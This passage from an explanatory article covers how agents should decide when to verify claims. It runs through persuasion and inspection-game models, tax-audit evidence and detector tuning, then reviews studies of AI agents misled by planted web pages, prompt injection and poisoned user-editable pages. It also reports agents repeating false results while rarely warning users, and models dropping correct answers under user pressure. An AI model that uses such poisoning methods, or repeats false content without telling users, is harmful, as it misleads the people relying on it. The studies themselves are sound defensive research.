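| What the supplier discloses | Good news about 40% of parts, half of them sound; the rest are faulty | Nothing |
| How often the agent checks | 20% | 40% |
| How often the agent ends up certain | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 10% | 12% |
| Agent's average spending on checks | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Agent's total loss | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Supplier's payoff | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Before the change, the supplier identified 60% of the parts as faulty and the agent settled another 20% by checking, so the agent was certain about 80% of them. After the change, the agent has only its own checks. It checks twice as often but becomes certain about only 40% of the parts.

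The supplier stops disclosing because it now earns more by staying silent. If it had kept disclosing, the agent would have checked every part with good news and rejected the faulty half, leaving 20% of all parts accepted. Each accepted part is worth 1 to the supplier and disclosure costs 0.15 per part, so the supplier would have earned an average of 0.05 per part. It earns 0.08 by staying silent, because the agent finds some sound parts by itself. The agent's loss would have fallen to 0.10 if the supplier had kept disclosing.

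The result holds only if κ lies between 2 and 4(1 − p), where p is the share of sound parts, the initial r lies between 4p and 4 − κ, and r rises to 2 or close to it. Receivers may differ only slightly in how sure they need to be before accepting, and their thresholds must be near 50%. Within those limits, every type of receiver ends up worse informed and worse off, averaged over its possible checking costs. Disclosure also has to be expensive, and in the example it takes half of what the supplier earns from accepted parts.

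Outside these limits, cheaper checks can let the supplier disclose less and still gain, because after mildly bad news the agent may check and find that the part is sound. When receivers' thresholds differ more widely, cheaper checks can increase disclosure, reduce it, or increase it again, depending on κ. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checks overturn exactly as many acceptances as they create. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, an earlier version of the work by Lukyanov and Safaryan, presented reduced disclosure as its main result, but the October 2026 revision qualifies that result.

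Besides costly disclosure, Lukyanov and Safaryan's model also differs from Matysková and Montes's in that receivers must either learn the whole truth or learn nothing, and a single public message has to suit receivers with different costs. Because of this, some receivers check even when disclosure is free. An AI agent's database queries are closer to Lukyanov and Safaryan's model.

### Sharing the results of checks

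Agents that work for the same company could share what they find. In an extension of Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the result of each check reaches all the other receivers with a certain probability, and the receivers decide whether to check before they know what the others found. Each then checks less, because another receiver might do it instead.

Suppose two receivers are each 40% sure that a part is sound, their thresholds are near 50%, and a check adds at most 0.5 to a receiver's loss. If they keep their results to themselves, each checks 80% of the time. If they always share, each checks 44% of the time, and the chance that a given receiver learns the truth falls from 80% to 69%. But each receiver's average loss also falls, from 0.24 to 0.17, because it often gets the answer without checking. Sharing would look like a mistake if we judged it by how often the agents check, or even by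 how often they learn the truth.

These figures hold the sender's message fixed. Lukyanov and Safaryan find a range where sharing makes the sender disclose more and cheaper checks make it disclose less, but they prove this only for a small probability of sharing.

### Checks that the sender plans for

A sender can also steer the receiver's checks towards particular cases. *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang, 2024; revised version published 2026) studies a check that has a fixed fee and sometimes fails. In one example, an online platform earns a commission on each sale. Product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer who buys gains the quality minus the price of 0.6.

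If customers can't check, the platform recommends everything with quality above 0.2. Recommended products then have an average quality of exactly 0.6, so customers buy all of them and gain nothing on average. Now suppose a customer can pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the quality 90% of the time. The platform's best policy sorts products into three groups.

| Quality | What the platform recommends | What the customer does |
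|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Nothing | Doesn't buy |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | Buy immediately | Buys without checking |
| 0.34 to 0.50, and above 0.92 | Buy, without the word "immediately" | Checks, and buys unless the check shows a quality below 0.6 |

The platform chooses the "buy immediately" group so that checking a product saves the customer no more than the fee. About a quarter of these products have a quality below 0.6, but none is below 0.5, so a check would prevent only small losses. The average saving would be about 0.01, which equals the fee.

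The remaining group combines the worst recommended products with the best. The group's average quality is 0.6, so a customer whose check fails still buys. Two-thirds of the products in this group aren't worth their price, and the platform loses most of those sales to successful checks. It accepts this because otherwise it would have to put these products in a group where they would give customers a reason to check everything.

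Sales fall from 80% of products to about 52%, and the customer's average gain rises from zero to about 0.07. The customer checks the 24% of products that the platform intends it to check. Like Matysková and Montes, Yang assumes free disclosure, so the checks here result from the fixed fee and the chance of failure. According to Lukyanov and Safaryan, the sender in the 2026 version never gains from cheaper or more reliable checks.

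In these models, the receiver decides whether to check after hearing the message. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026), the receiver instead commits to a rate of checking after learning the sender's policy but before hearing the message. This resembles an agent that decides how closely to monitor a source based on the source's general reliability. With two states and two actions, the receiver checks more when the policy would leave it wrong more often, so the sender can reduce checking only by making its messages more informative overall. The sender never discloses less than it would without checks, and it discloses strictly more under conditions given in the paper. The model also assumes free disclosure, so this result doesn't contradict the case in which the supplier withdraws.

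### Senders who cannot commit

All these models assume that the sender follows its announced policy. A supplier's web page or an email to an AI agent usually comes with no such guarantee. The sender may have run tests that it doesn't mention, or it may have made up the results.

Hidden tests don't necessarily change the outcome. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender that privately runs as many tests as it can and shows only the results it likes, but can't fake them. The paper proves that this sender can still do as well as a committed one if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that the sender likes no better than any it would get under commitment. Such a response always exists if the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth, as with a supplier that only wants to sell.

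Suppose half of products are good, and a buyer must be 75% sure a product is good before adopting it. Good products always pass a test, and bad ones pass 20% of the time by luck. Half of sellers can run the test only once, a quarter can run it twice, an eighth three times, and so on. Each seller with at least one pass shows just one. A third of the sellers with bad products will then have a pass to show, so a buyer who allows for hidden failures is 75% sure the product is good after seeing a pass.

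A buyer who takes the pass at face value is 83% sure, while one who allows for hidden failures is less sure. If both check whenever their confidence is below 80%, only the second will check. The first has seen the same genuine evidence but misread it. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the receiver always correctly allows for hidden failures and cannot run its own check.

If the sender can fake evidence, its message may carry little information, and the receiver has to look elsewhere, for example by comparing sources. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study two experts who choose what to find out and can then say anything. They prove that in one equilibrium, an expert does as well as if it could commit to telling the truth, because the receiver can compare the two reports.

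Checks may matter more when senders are less bound by their announced plans. Zhou, in *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design*, studied senders with this kind of limited commitment in theory and in an experiment. Easier verification greatly improved the flow of information when commitment was low, but had little effect when it was high.

### Receivers who misjudge the evidence

Zhou also found that people in the experiment responded to verification less than the theory predicts. The pattern fits two known errors, base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something was to begin with) and changing one's mind too little.

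Base-rate neglect would affect how often an agent checks. In the supplier example with r = 1, every sound part and three-sevenths of the faulty ones get good news. An agent that takes into account that only 30% of parts are sound is 50% sure a part is sound after good news, so it checks half the time. An agent that starts from even odds is 70% sure, so it checks only 30% of the time, even though half the parts that get good news are faulty.

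If a receiver updates correctly, a sender can make it more confident about some cases only by making it less confident about others. The sender doesn't face that trade-off with a language model whose stated confidence rises with an approving tone, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It can raise the model's confidence above the threshold below which the model checks, in every case, without supplying any evidence.

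## Known thresholds against random checks

A sender that knows an agent's threshold can keep its false claims just below that threshold. If the agent checks at random instead, any claim might be checked, so the sender has to weigh what it gains from a lie against the chance of being caught.

### An inspection game

Suppose a sender makes a claim and a receiver decides whether to check it before acting. The receiver loses 1 point by checking, and a check always reveals the truth. If a falsehood gets through, the receiver loses 20 and the sender gains 10. If the receiver catches a falsehood, the sender loses 90, perhaps because it loses a contract. The sender gets 0 for telling the truth.

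If the receiver always checked, the sender would never lie, so checking would be pointless. But if the receiver then stopped checking, the sender would always lie. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behavior alone, the sender lies at random and the receiver checks at random.

If the receiver checks with probability q, a lie earns the sender an average of

10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q

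This is zero when q is 10%. The sender would always lie if the receiver checked less often, and never lie if the receiver checked more often. If the sender lies with probability p, the receiver loses 20p on average by skipping a check and 1 by checking. These losses are equal when p is 5%. So the receiver checks 10% of claims, and the sender lies in 5% of all claims.

Each side's rate is the one that leaves the other side indifferent, so it depends on the other side's payoffs.

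| Change to the game | Receiver checks | Sender lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Being caught costs the sender 190 | 5% | 5% |
| A check costs the receiver 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| An undetected lie costs the receiver 100 | 10% | 1% |

An agent's checking rate is a poor measure of how well it is protected. A harsher penalty for lying makes the agent check less often but doesn't change how often it is lied to, while making checks easier reduces lying without changing how often the agent checks.

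Random checking alone does not help the receiver in the original game, where it loses an average of 1 per claim, the same as it would by checking every claim. It does better if it can commit to a rate before the sender acts. If it announces that it will check 11% of claims and the sender believes it, the sender loses an average of 1 by lying. The sender then tells the truth, and the receiver loses only 0.11 per claim.

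These checks never find anything, so the receiver is tempted to skip them, and a sender that expects this will start lying again. An AI agent may be better able than a person to keep checking at the committed rate, because its designer can set the rate in a program that the agent can't override. But an operator who sees a long log of clean checks may still switch the program off.

Random checks also need a penalty. The checking rate needed to deter lying is the sender's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the sender's loss if caught. With a gain of 10, the rate is 1% if the loss is 990, 50% if the loss is 10, and 100% if the sender loses nothing. Someone who can open a new email account after each failed attempt loses almost nothing, so the rate must be close to 100%. A penalty also cannot deter an honest mistake, such as a customer forgetting to mention a move.

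### Fixed lines and lotteries in audit theory

Economists have compared fixed thresholds with random audits since the 1970s. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties who share the risk of an income that only one of them can see. The other party can learn the income only through an audit, which uses resources. Before either knows the income, they agree on which incomes lead to an audit and how much the informed party will pay.

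All unaudited claims must carry the same payment, because otherwise the informed party would always claim whichever unaudited income required the smallest payment. Townsend considered rules that audit each income either always or never, and proved, under certain assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that the best one audits every income below a cut-off and none above it. An ordinary loan works this way, since the borrower either pays a fixed amount or declares that it can't and opens its books. Insurance with a deductible does too, since the insurer neither investigates nor pays for small losses.

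A publicly known cut-off can't be exploited if people gain nothing by staying under it. Compare two AI agents that handle damage claims for a shop. One pays any claim up to $20 without checking, so a customer with no damage can ask for $19. The other pays nothing for damage below $20 and checks every larger claim, so a false claim for $19 earns nothing. The drawback is that customers with real losses below $20 get nothing either.

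Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than the fixed rule, and he called this a major criticism of the rule. Suppose a firm earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and owes its lender 50 or 20 accordingly. In a good year, an honest firm keeps 50. A firm that pretends the year was bad keeps 80 unless the lender audits it, in which case it loses everything. The lender doesn't need to audit every claim of a bad year. A firm that cares only about its average income will be honest if the audit probability is at least 37.5%, because at that probability lying also leaves it with an average of 50 (62.5% of 80). Townsend's firm dislikes risk, which lowers the required probability. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its income, 21% is enough.

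Random audits are the best choice in very general circumstances, for insurance claims as well as taxes, often with a reward for people whose reports turn out to be true. But Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, found that auditing everyone who reports an income below a cut-off does at least as well as auditing at random, which seems to contradict this. If the tax and the fine are fixed sums, the cut-off is also the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

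The two results compare different things. Reinganum and Wilde's random audits ignore what people report, while Townsend's lottery covers only suspicious reports. The size of the possible penalty also matters. Suppose that ten of 100 taxpayers earn too little to owe a tax, and the other 90 owe $2,000 each. The government can take at most the entire income of a liar it catches. An honest person who owes the tax and has income I keeps I − 2,000, while a liar keeps I unless audited. If people care only about how much they keep on average, the audit probability must be at least 2,000/I to deter lying, so the hardest person to deter is the poorest one who owes the tax.

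| | Tax starts at an income of $10,000 | Tax starts at an income of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability needed | 20% | 100% |
| Audits if the government ignores the reports | 20 | 100 |
| Audits if it checks everyone who claims to owe nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Audits if it holds a lottery among those people | 2 | 10 |

In the first column, the lottery needs only a fifth as many audits as the cut-off. In the second column, a person who earns exactly $2,000 has nothing left after paying honestly, so no fine can leave them worse off for lying. Only the certainty of an audit will deter them, and the cut-off does as well as the lottery.

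Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article from March 1986, describes a scheme by Kim Border and Joel Sobel that improves on both the cut-off and uniform random audits. The probability of an audit falls as reported income rises, liars pay fines, and people found to have told the truth get a rebate, though Border doubted that rebates would ever become law. In the inspection game, paying the sender 100 whenever a check confirms its claim would halve the checking rate needed to keep it honest, from 10% to 5%. The payments would average 5 per claim, far more than the saving on checks, so they make sense only if the receiver can recover the money, perhaps by negotiating lower prices.

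Some schemes combine a threshold with random checks. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find that this is best for someone who is dividing up a good and can audit only some of the people who want it. The threshold can also be a length of time. In Ravikumar and Zhang (2012), *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, a taxpayer starts with a low income that may rise at any moment. The best policy is to do no audits at first, then audit with some probability once the taxpayer has reported a low income for long enough. An agent could likewise use a stored address without checking it at first, then check it at random once it has been stored for long enough.

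### Auditors who can't commit

A cut-off rule depends heavily on the tax authority's commitment to carrying out its audits. According to the Caltech article, taxpayers with incomes above the cut-off can safely report incomes as low as the cut-off, while those below it tell the truth because they know they will be audited. The authority therefore audits only people who have no reason to lie. Skipping those audits would save money, but taxpayers would lie if they expected the authority to skip them.

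In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde model how taxpayers and the tax authority respond to each other. In the version Caltech describes, the authority can't commit to an audit rule in advance and audits only when the returns it receives make an audit worthwhile. Some taxpayers always comply, and others lie when it pays. Changing the share of potential liars doesn't affect the number of audits or lies.

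The inspection game gives the same result. Suppose only half of the senders would ever lie. The receiver is still indifferent between checking and not checking only when 5% of all claims are false, so each potential liar lies 10% of the time instead of 5%. If only 10% of senders would ever lie, each lies half the time. Once their share falls below 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and they lie every time. Without a commitment to check, dishonest senders can therefore lie more often when most other senders are honest.

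In the 1980s, the American tax authority used several kinds of check at once. Computers compared each return with reports from employers, which left little point in lying about wages. Every two or three years, auditors examined about 50,000 returns chosen at random. The authority used the results to build a secret scoring formula, then audited the other returns that scored highest.

The designer of an AI agent could copy this arrangement and use the results of random checks to improve the trigger signal, since those checks also cover cases where the agent is confident. Keeping the formula secret is less dependable, because a sender that can submit many claims may be able to work it out from the responses.

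### Firms that stay under the line

Spanish tax data show how firms respond to a threshold they know about. A special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The tax rules are the same on both sides of the threshold, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that many firms report revenue just below the threshold.

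The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of revenue away from the threshold to estimate how many firms would have reported each amount if the threshold did not exist. In a working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) used 285,570 observations from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that firms in the affected range cut their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. That average includes firms that did not respond. The firms that responded cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

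Just above the line, average spending on materials drops sharply as a share of revenue, while the share spent on wages rises. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that many firms below the line were hiding sales, exaggerating their purchases and understating their wages. Firms could also have stayed under the line by producing and selling less, but they argue that this alone can't explain both changes.

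Closer monitoring seems to have mattered more to these firms than a lower tax rate. Firms below a separate revenue threshold, which changed over the years, could pay 30% instead of 35% on part of their profits. In an online appendix, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2017) found no cluster of firms below that threshold except in 2004, when it coincided with the monitoring threshold.

The response was also stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where both buyer and seller keep records of a sale. Shops and restaurants that sell to the public have less to fear from an extra auditor. Senders to an AI agent may likewise try hardest to avoid the checks most likely to expose them. If so, an agent with a good check and a known threshold would see few bad claims above the threshold, and its operator could wrongly conclude that bad claims are rare.

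### A known line can help

In Italy, by contrast, the tax authority gave small businesses software that calculated the revenue it expected from a business like theirs. Those that declared at least that amount were exempt from one type of audit. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori examined more than 26 million of these declarations in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (2024) and found a large cluster at the expected amount.

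Such a threshold leads some firms to declare more revenue and others to declare less. Suppose the expected revenue is €100,000. A firm that earned €120,000 and would have declared €80,000 may declare €100,000 to get the exemption. A firm that earned €130,000 and would have declared €110,000 may also declare €100,000. A reform introduced in stages from 2011 gave more protection to firms that reached the threshold and promised closer attention to those that did not. Firms above the threshold became less compliant relative to others, and firms below it became more compliant. In the affected industries, average reported profits rose by 16.2% over six years.

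Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the published threshold worked better than a secret rule of auditing everyone at the same rate would have. They had no secret rule to observe, so they infer this from a model. But the increase in reported profits is direct evidence that publishing a threshold need not reduce compliance.

In Spain, a firm avoided attention by reporting less, and in Italy by reporting more. Italy also set a different threshold for each firm, so a large business could not avoid attention by reporting a figure meant for a small one. Exemptions from an AI agent's checks can differ in the same way. Exempting claims that come with a signed record from a delivery company gives senders a reason to supply signed records, while exempting claims that seem unsurprising gives liars a reason to make their claims unsurprising.

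### Adding up small deviations

A threshold applied to each claim separately doesn't limit the total error. Suppose an agent pays invoices for a service that should cost about $100 and checks any invoice that is more than $5 too high. A supplier that overcharges by $4 every time will never trigger a check.

The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running score instead. For each invoice, the agent adds the difference from the expected price and subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation. The agent resets the score to zero if it becomes negative, and checks when it passes a limit. With an allowance of $1 and a limit of $10, the scores could develop as follows.

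| Invoice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest supplier: difference from $100 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Honest supplier: score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcharging supplier: difference from $100 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | | |
| Overcharging supplier: score | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 (check) | | |

The agent catches the second supplier on the fourth invoice, after overpaying $16. Resetting the score to zero stops a supplier from building up credit with cheap invoices and then using it to overcharge.

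This test's threshold is also known, so a supplier can keep its score at zero by adding exactly $1 to each invoice. Over 1,000 invoices, the most it could take without triggering a check is $1,010 ($1 per invoice plus the $10 limit). With the single $5 threshold, it could take $5,000. A fixed detector limits the harm from small deviations but does not prevent it. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) shows that tuning such a detector to give fewer false alarms can allow more harm.

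### Checks that follow the stakes

An agent can also choose which claims to check by how much is at stake rather than how surprising they are. A sender can often easily make a false claim look ordinary, but lowering the stakes usually reduces what the sender can gain.

A fixed line on the amount still invites senders to split their claims. If an agent checks only claims above $50, a sender can replace one false claim for $100 with ten for $10 and collect the full amount. A random check whose probability rises with the amount avoids this. Suppose the sender gains whatever it claims and loses $90 each time it's caught. By the formula from the inspection game, these are the lowest rates at which lying doesn't pay:

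| Amount claimed | Probability of a check |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1.1% |
| $10 | 10% |
| $100 | 53% |
| $900 | 91% |

At these rates, a false claim of any size earns the sender nothing on average, so ten small ones earn nothing either. The sender that splits its $100 claim now has a 65% chance of facing at least one check, up from 53%. Slightly higher rates would make every false claim lose the sender money on average.

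To use this method, the agent needs to know roughly what the sender gains and loses, which may be very different from what the agent itself has at stake. An attacker might gain only $10 from a false address that leads the agent to lose a $1,000 laptop. Checking 10% of the time would deter the attacker if the penalty is certain. If the attacker can't be punished, the agent should instead check whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of the check.

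### A test with two language models

Language models may not respond to a possible penalty as the sender in the inspection game does. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested random audits on two agents running on GPT-4.1. One agent, the trader, proposed a financial position and made claims about it, such as that its risk was within the limit. The other, the risk manager, audited the claims with a set probability and then approved or rejected the proposal. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

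In borderline cases that complied with the limits, the risk manager approved more than 96% of proposals that came with claims. Without claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every time. Much of this difference follows from the design, since the rules told the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that lacked claims it could audit.

The audits themselves made little visible difference. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of approved proposals broke the limits even when the risk manager never audited, so there was hardly any harmful lying to deter. Audits slightly lowered the two agents' combined payoff, from 1.64 with no audits to 1.54 with constant ones.

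Bańka and Chudziak also varied the trader's payoffs while keeping the audit rate at 30%. Their formula for when lying stops benefiting the trader matches the one in the inspection game, apart from the cost of writing an explanation. The third column shows the rates calculated without that cost.

| Trader's gain from approval | Loss if caught | Audit rate needed to deter lying | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
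|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

A trader that cared only about its payoff would have lied in the first two rows, where audits were too rare to make honesty the better strategy. This trader almost never got a bad proposal through in any row. Bańka and Chudziak see the low rates as a sign that audits deter deception, but the model may tend not to lie even without audits, or may have failed to calculate what it could gain by lying.

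They also conclude that checking one randomly chosen claim out of four is about as safe as checking them all. In that version, the audits never found a false claim and each interaction was separate, so the trader could not have learned from being caught. A stronger test would start with an agent that often lies when nobody checks, put it through many rounds of audits and penalties, and measure whether it lies less as the audit rate rises.

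## When the source or the challenger is wrong

In the inspection game, a check always revealed the truth. An AI agent usually checks by searching the web, where some pages are wrong, so a search protects the agent only if it can tell good results from bad ones. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT took from an unreliable page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

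### One bad page among the search results

To see how common bad pages are, Dong and colleagues had a language model write questions for 1,000 invented people and collected up to ten top Google results for each question. A model judged that 380 of the 8,933 results, or 4.3%, came from probable content farms, which are sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. If such pages were spread evenly across searches, about one in five searches with five results would include at least one. They probably cluster around certain topics, so the true share is likely lower.

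The researchers also gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without search. Searching changed its answer to 46 of them. Most of these changes made the model more accepting of risky treatments, often because it had found anecdotal blogs. The researchers didn't compare the answers with correct ones, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

The main experiment used 300 harmless questions, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection (text on a page that an agent may mistake for an instruction). The researchers added one unreliable page to the real results of the agent's first search. Another language model judged whether the answer contained the intended harm. They tested 17 models and three agent designs. One design always searches for the user's exact question before answering. Another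 lets the model decide whether to search, and for what, up to three times. The "deep research" design splits the question into parts and searches in rounds before answering.

| Model | Always searches | Chooses when to search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
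| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

The figures are the shares of runs with an unsafe answer, and 90.5% was the highest in the experiment. Across 15 of the models, the average was 68.3% with automatic search and 54.9% when the model chose whether to search. All 15 did better when they chose. Without the added page, under 1% of answers were unsafe on average, so almost all the harm came from what the agents found.

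Choosing could help because an agent that skips the search never sees the bad page, or because an agent that searches again gets a second set of results without it. But the way the researchers selected their questions probably exaggerates the difference. They kept a question only if Qwen3-8B, searching automatically, gave the unsafe answer with the bad page and a safe one without it. They kept 300 of about 2,600 candidates, so for all 300 the bad page was already known to mislead one agent that always searches. For the same reason, the 90.5% figure doesn't estimate how often a bad page misleads an agent in ordinary use.

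Some of the agents could have recognized the bad pages. When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to screen the results before an agent saw them, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the unsafe answers. A reminder in the agent's prompt that some pages might be unreliable had little effect. GPT-5-mini seems to have done some screening unprompted. When its reasoning summary included a discussion of the sources' credibility, 15% of answers were unsafe, compared with 35% in the other runs. But answers were no safer when the summary included a warning about the bad page itself (19% unsafe) than when it did not (14%).

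### When every result repeats the same error

All 17 models came out between January and October 2025. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested more recent models in September 2026. They made the test harder in one respect by replacing the correct answer with a plausible false one throughout the search results, so the agent had only its own memory to check them against.

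Across 14 models, agents gave the false answer 68.0% of the time. Even on questions that a model could answer correctly without searching, it gave the false answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after searching. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a subset of the questions. These models gave the false answer about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time when they had known the right one.

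It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to accept a search result that contradicts its own answer. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of an answer and searches are right 99% of the time. If a search contradicts the agent, Bayes' rule gives only a 16% chance that the agent's answer was right, so it should switch to the search's answer. But this reasoning doesn't justify every error. Agents still repeated the false answer 12.6% of the time when it belonged to a different question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

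In many of these failures, something like a trigger had already fired. Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false. A separate test used a tool that ran code and returned altered numbers. In the runs where one Qwen model reported a false number, it had first noted a conflict 88% of the time, and it mentioned the correct number 73% of the time. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user.

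Yang and colleagues then told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. In the search test, this reduced false answers from 75.4% to 70.0% and did not lower accuracy when the results were correct. The benefit may have been small because every further search returned the same false answer. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew reduced false answers to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

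Labeling results with their source made little difference either. False answers fell to about 72%, whether the label was Reuters or Reddit. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes technical systems that record where information comes from. Such records could help a program that filters results, but these tests suggest that many models would make little use of them on their own.

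### Misleading documents in long investigations

An agent that spends longer on a question has more chances to find errors, but also to pick them up. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues studied this with 100 research tasks. For each task they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, varying the writing style and the apparent authority of the institution. They kept only documents that five language models with search tools all judged misleading and that passed a further manual screening, which left 5,933. They then added some of these to the sources available to two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models.

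No report endorsed the false conclusion as its own when the agents saw none of these documents. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more documents made little difference, with 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. The document's rank in the search results also made almost no difference. Documents that looked like academic papers misled the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

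Timing mattered most. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the documents were there from the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that checks a source just before acting is in a similar position, because it has no later step to test what it found.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, reached the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files in this test, and an agent may have more reason to trust local files than a web page.

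Three of the five models that had judged every document misleading also ran the research agents. They could identify a false document when that was their only task, but often relied on it while working on something else. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to get agents in DeerFlow to use this ability during research. They prompted the agent to treat information as unverified until it found independent support, and they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim.

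| Model running DeerFlow | Range or result |
|---|---|
| All three, no defense | 60% to 76% |
| All three, prompt only | 37% to 57% |
| All three, second agent only | 20% to 58% |
| All three, both defenses | 15% to 62% |
| Intern-S1-Pro, prompt only | 57% |
| Intern-S1-Pro, second agent only | 58% |
| Intern-S1-Pro, both defenses | 62% |

For Intern-S1-Pro, adding the second agent to the prompt made the result slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that the second agent searched the same sources, including the misleading documents, so it could find the false claim again and accept it.

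### Checks that an outsider provokes

The researchers controlled the search results in these experiments, but outsiders can do something similar on the real web. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that, on many common topics such as investments or antivirus software, research agents kept returning to the same few pages on sites that anyone can edit, including Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding as few as 13 words to one of these pages could be enough for agents to retrieve the text in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports. Excluding such sites stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

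The error can also come from other agents. *False Belief Dissemination* (2026) simulated a social network of agents that could search articles written by one another. One model, Qwen3-8B, accepted a false belief 84% to 88% of the time when it could search these articles, compared with 7% to 30% when it could only talk to other agents, use its memory or do both.

The risk is greater if the same person can trigger a check and influence what it returns. Suppose an agent is about to send a laptop when an email says that the customer has moved and gives a new address. Suppose also that 2% of customers have moved and half of those send such an email, while a thief sends one for 1% of the customers who haven't moved. By Bayes' rule, the email raises the probability of a move from 2% to about 50%. The agent has good reason to check, but not to use the new address, which is wrong about half the time.

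If the agent phones the number it already has on file, it can find out who sent the email. If it replies to the email instead, an honest customer and a thief will both confirm the new address, so the check is useless and the probability that the customer has moved stays at about 50%. But an agent that assumes its checks are right 99% of the time would put the chance of error at 1%. With $1,000 at stake, it would expect to lose about $10 by shipping the laptop, less than the $20 cost of holding it, when the true expected loss is about $500.

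An agent that ignored the email would have shipped to the old address, and the thief would have gained nothing. But it would also have sent parcels to the wrong place for every customer who really had moved. The agent should therefore check when it gets such an email, but choose for itself which source to use.

### When a user says the agent is wrong

A challenge from a user is another reason to check, and it can be right or wrong. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured how well seven models distinguish right challenges from wrong ones. They use the term "epistemic vigilance", which psychologists and philosophers use for people's ability to judge both a speaker and what the speaker says. A vigilant listener accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones, so a model that never changes its mind isn't vigilant.

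The researchers asked each model questions on subjects such as law, health, mathematics and science, and kept the ones it answered the same way every time. From these, they selected up to 150 that the model got right and 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer in the first group and the right answer in the second. The researchers calculated sensitivity and bias from how often the model gave in to the user in each group, using the same signal detection formulas as earlier.

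The user might disagree, claim expertise, repeat the answer or cite a textbook. The messages never included an argument or the textbook's content, and the models could not look it up. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check.

| Model | Gave up a right answer: asked to double-check | Gave up a right answer: user disagreed | Corrected a wrong answer: user disagreed | Gave up a right answer: user cited a textbook | Corrected a wrong answer: user cited a textbook |
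|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1% | 3% | 40% | 14% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 46% | 14% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 55% | 79% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 11% | 53% | 83% | 78% | 86% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 56% | 84% | 81% | 91% |
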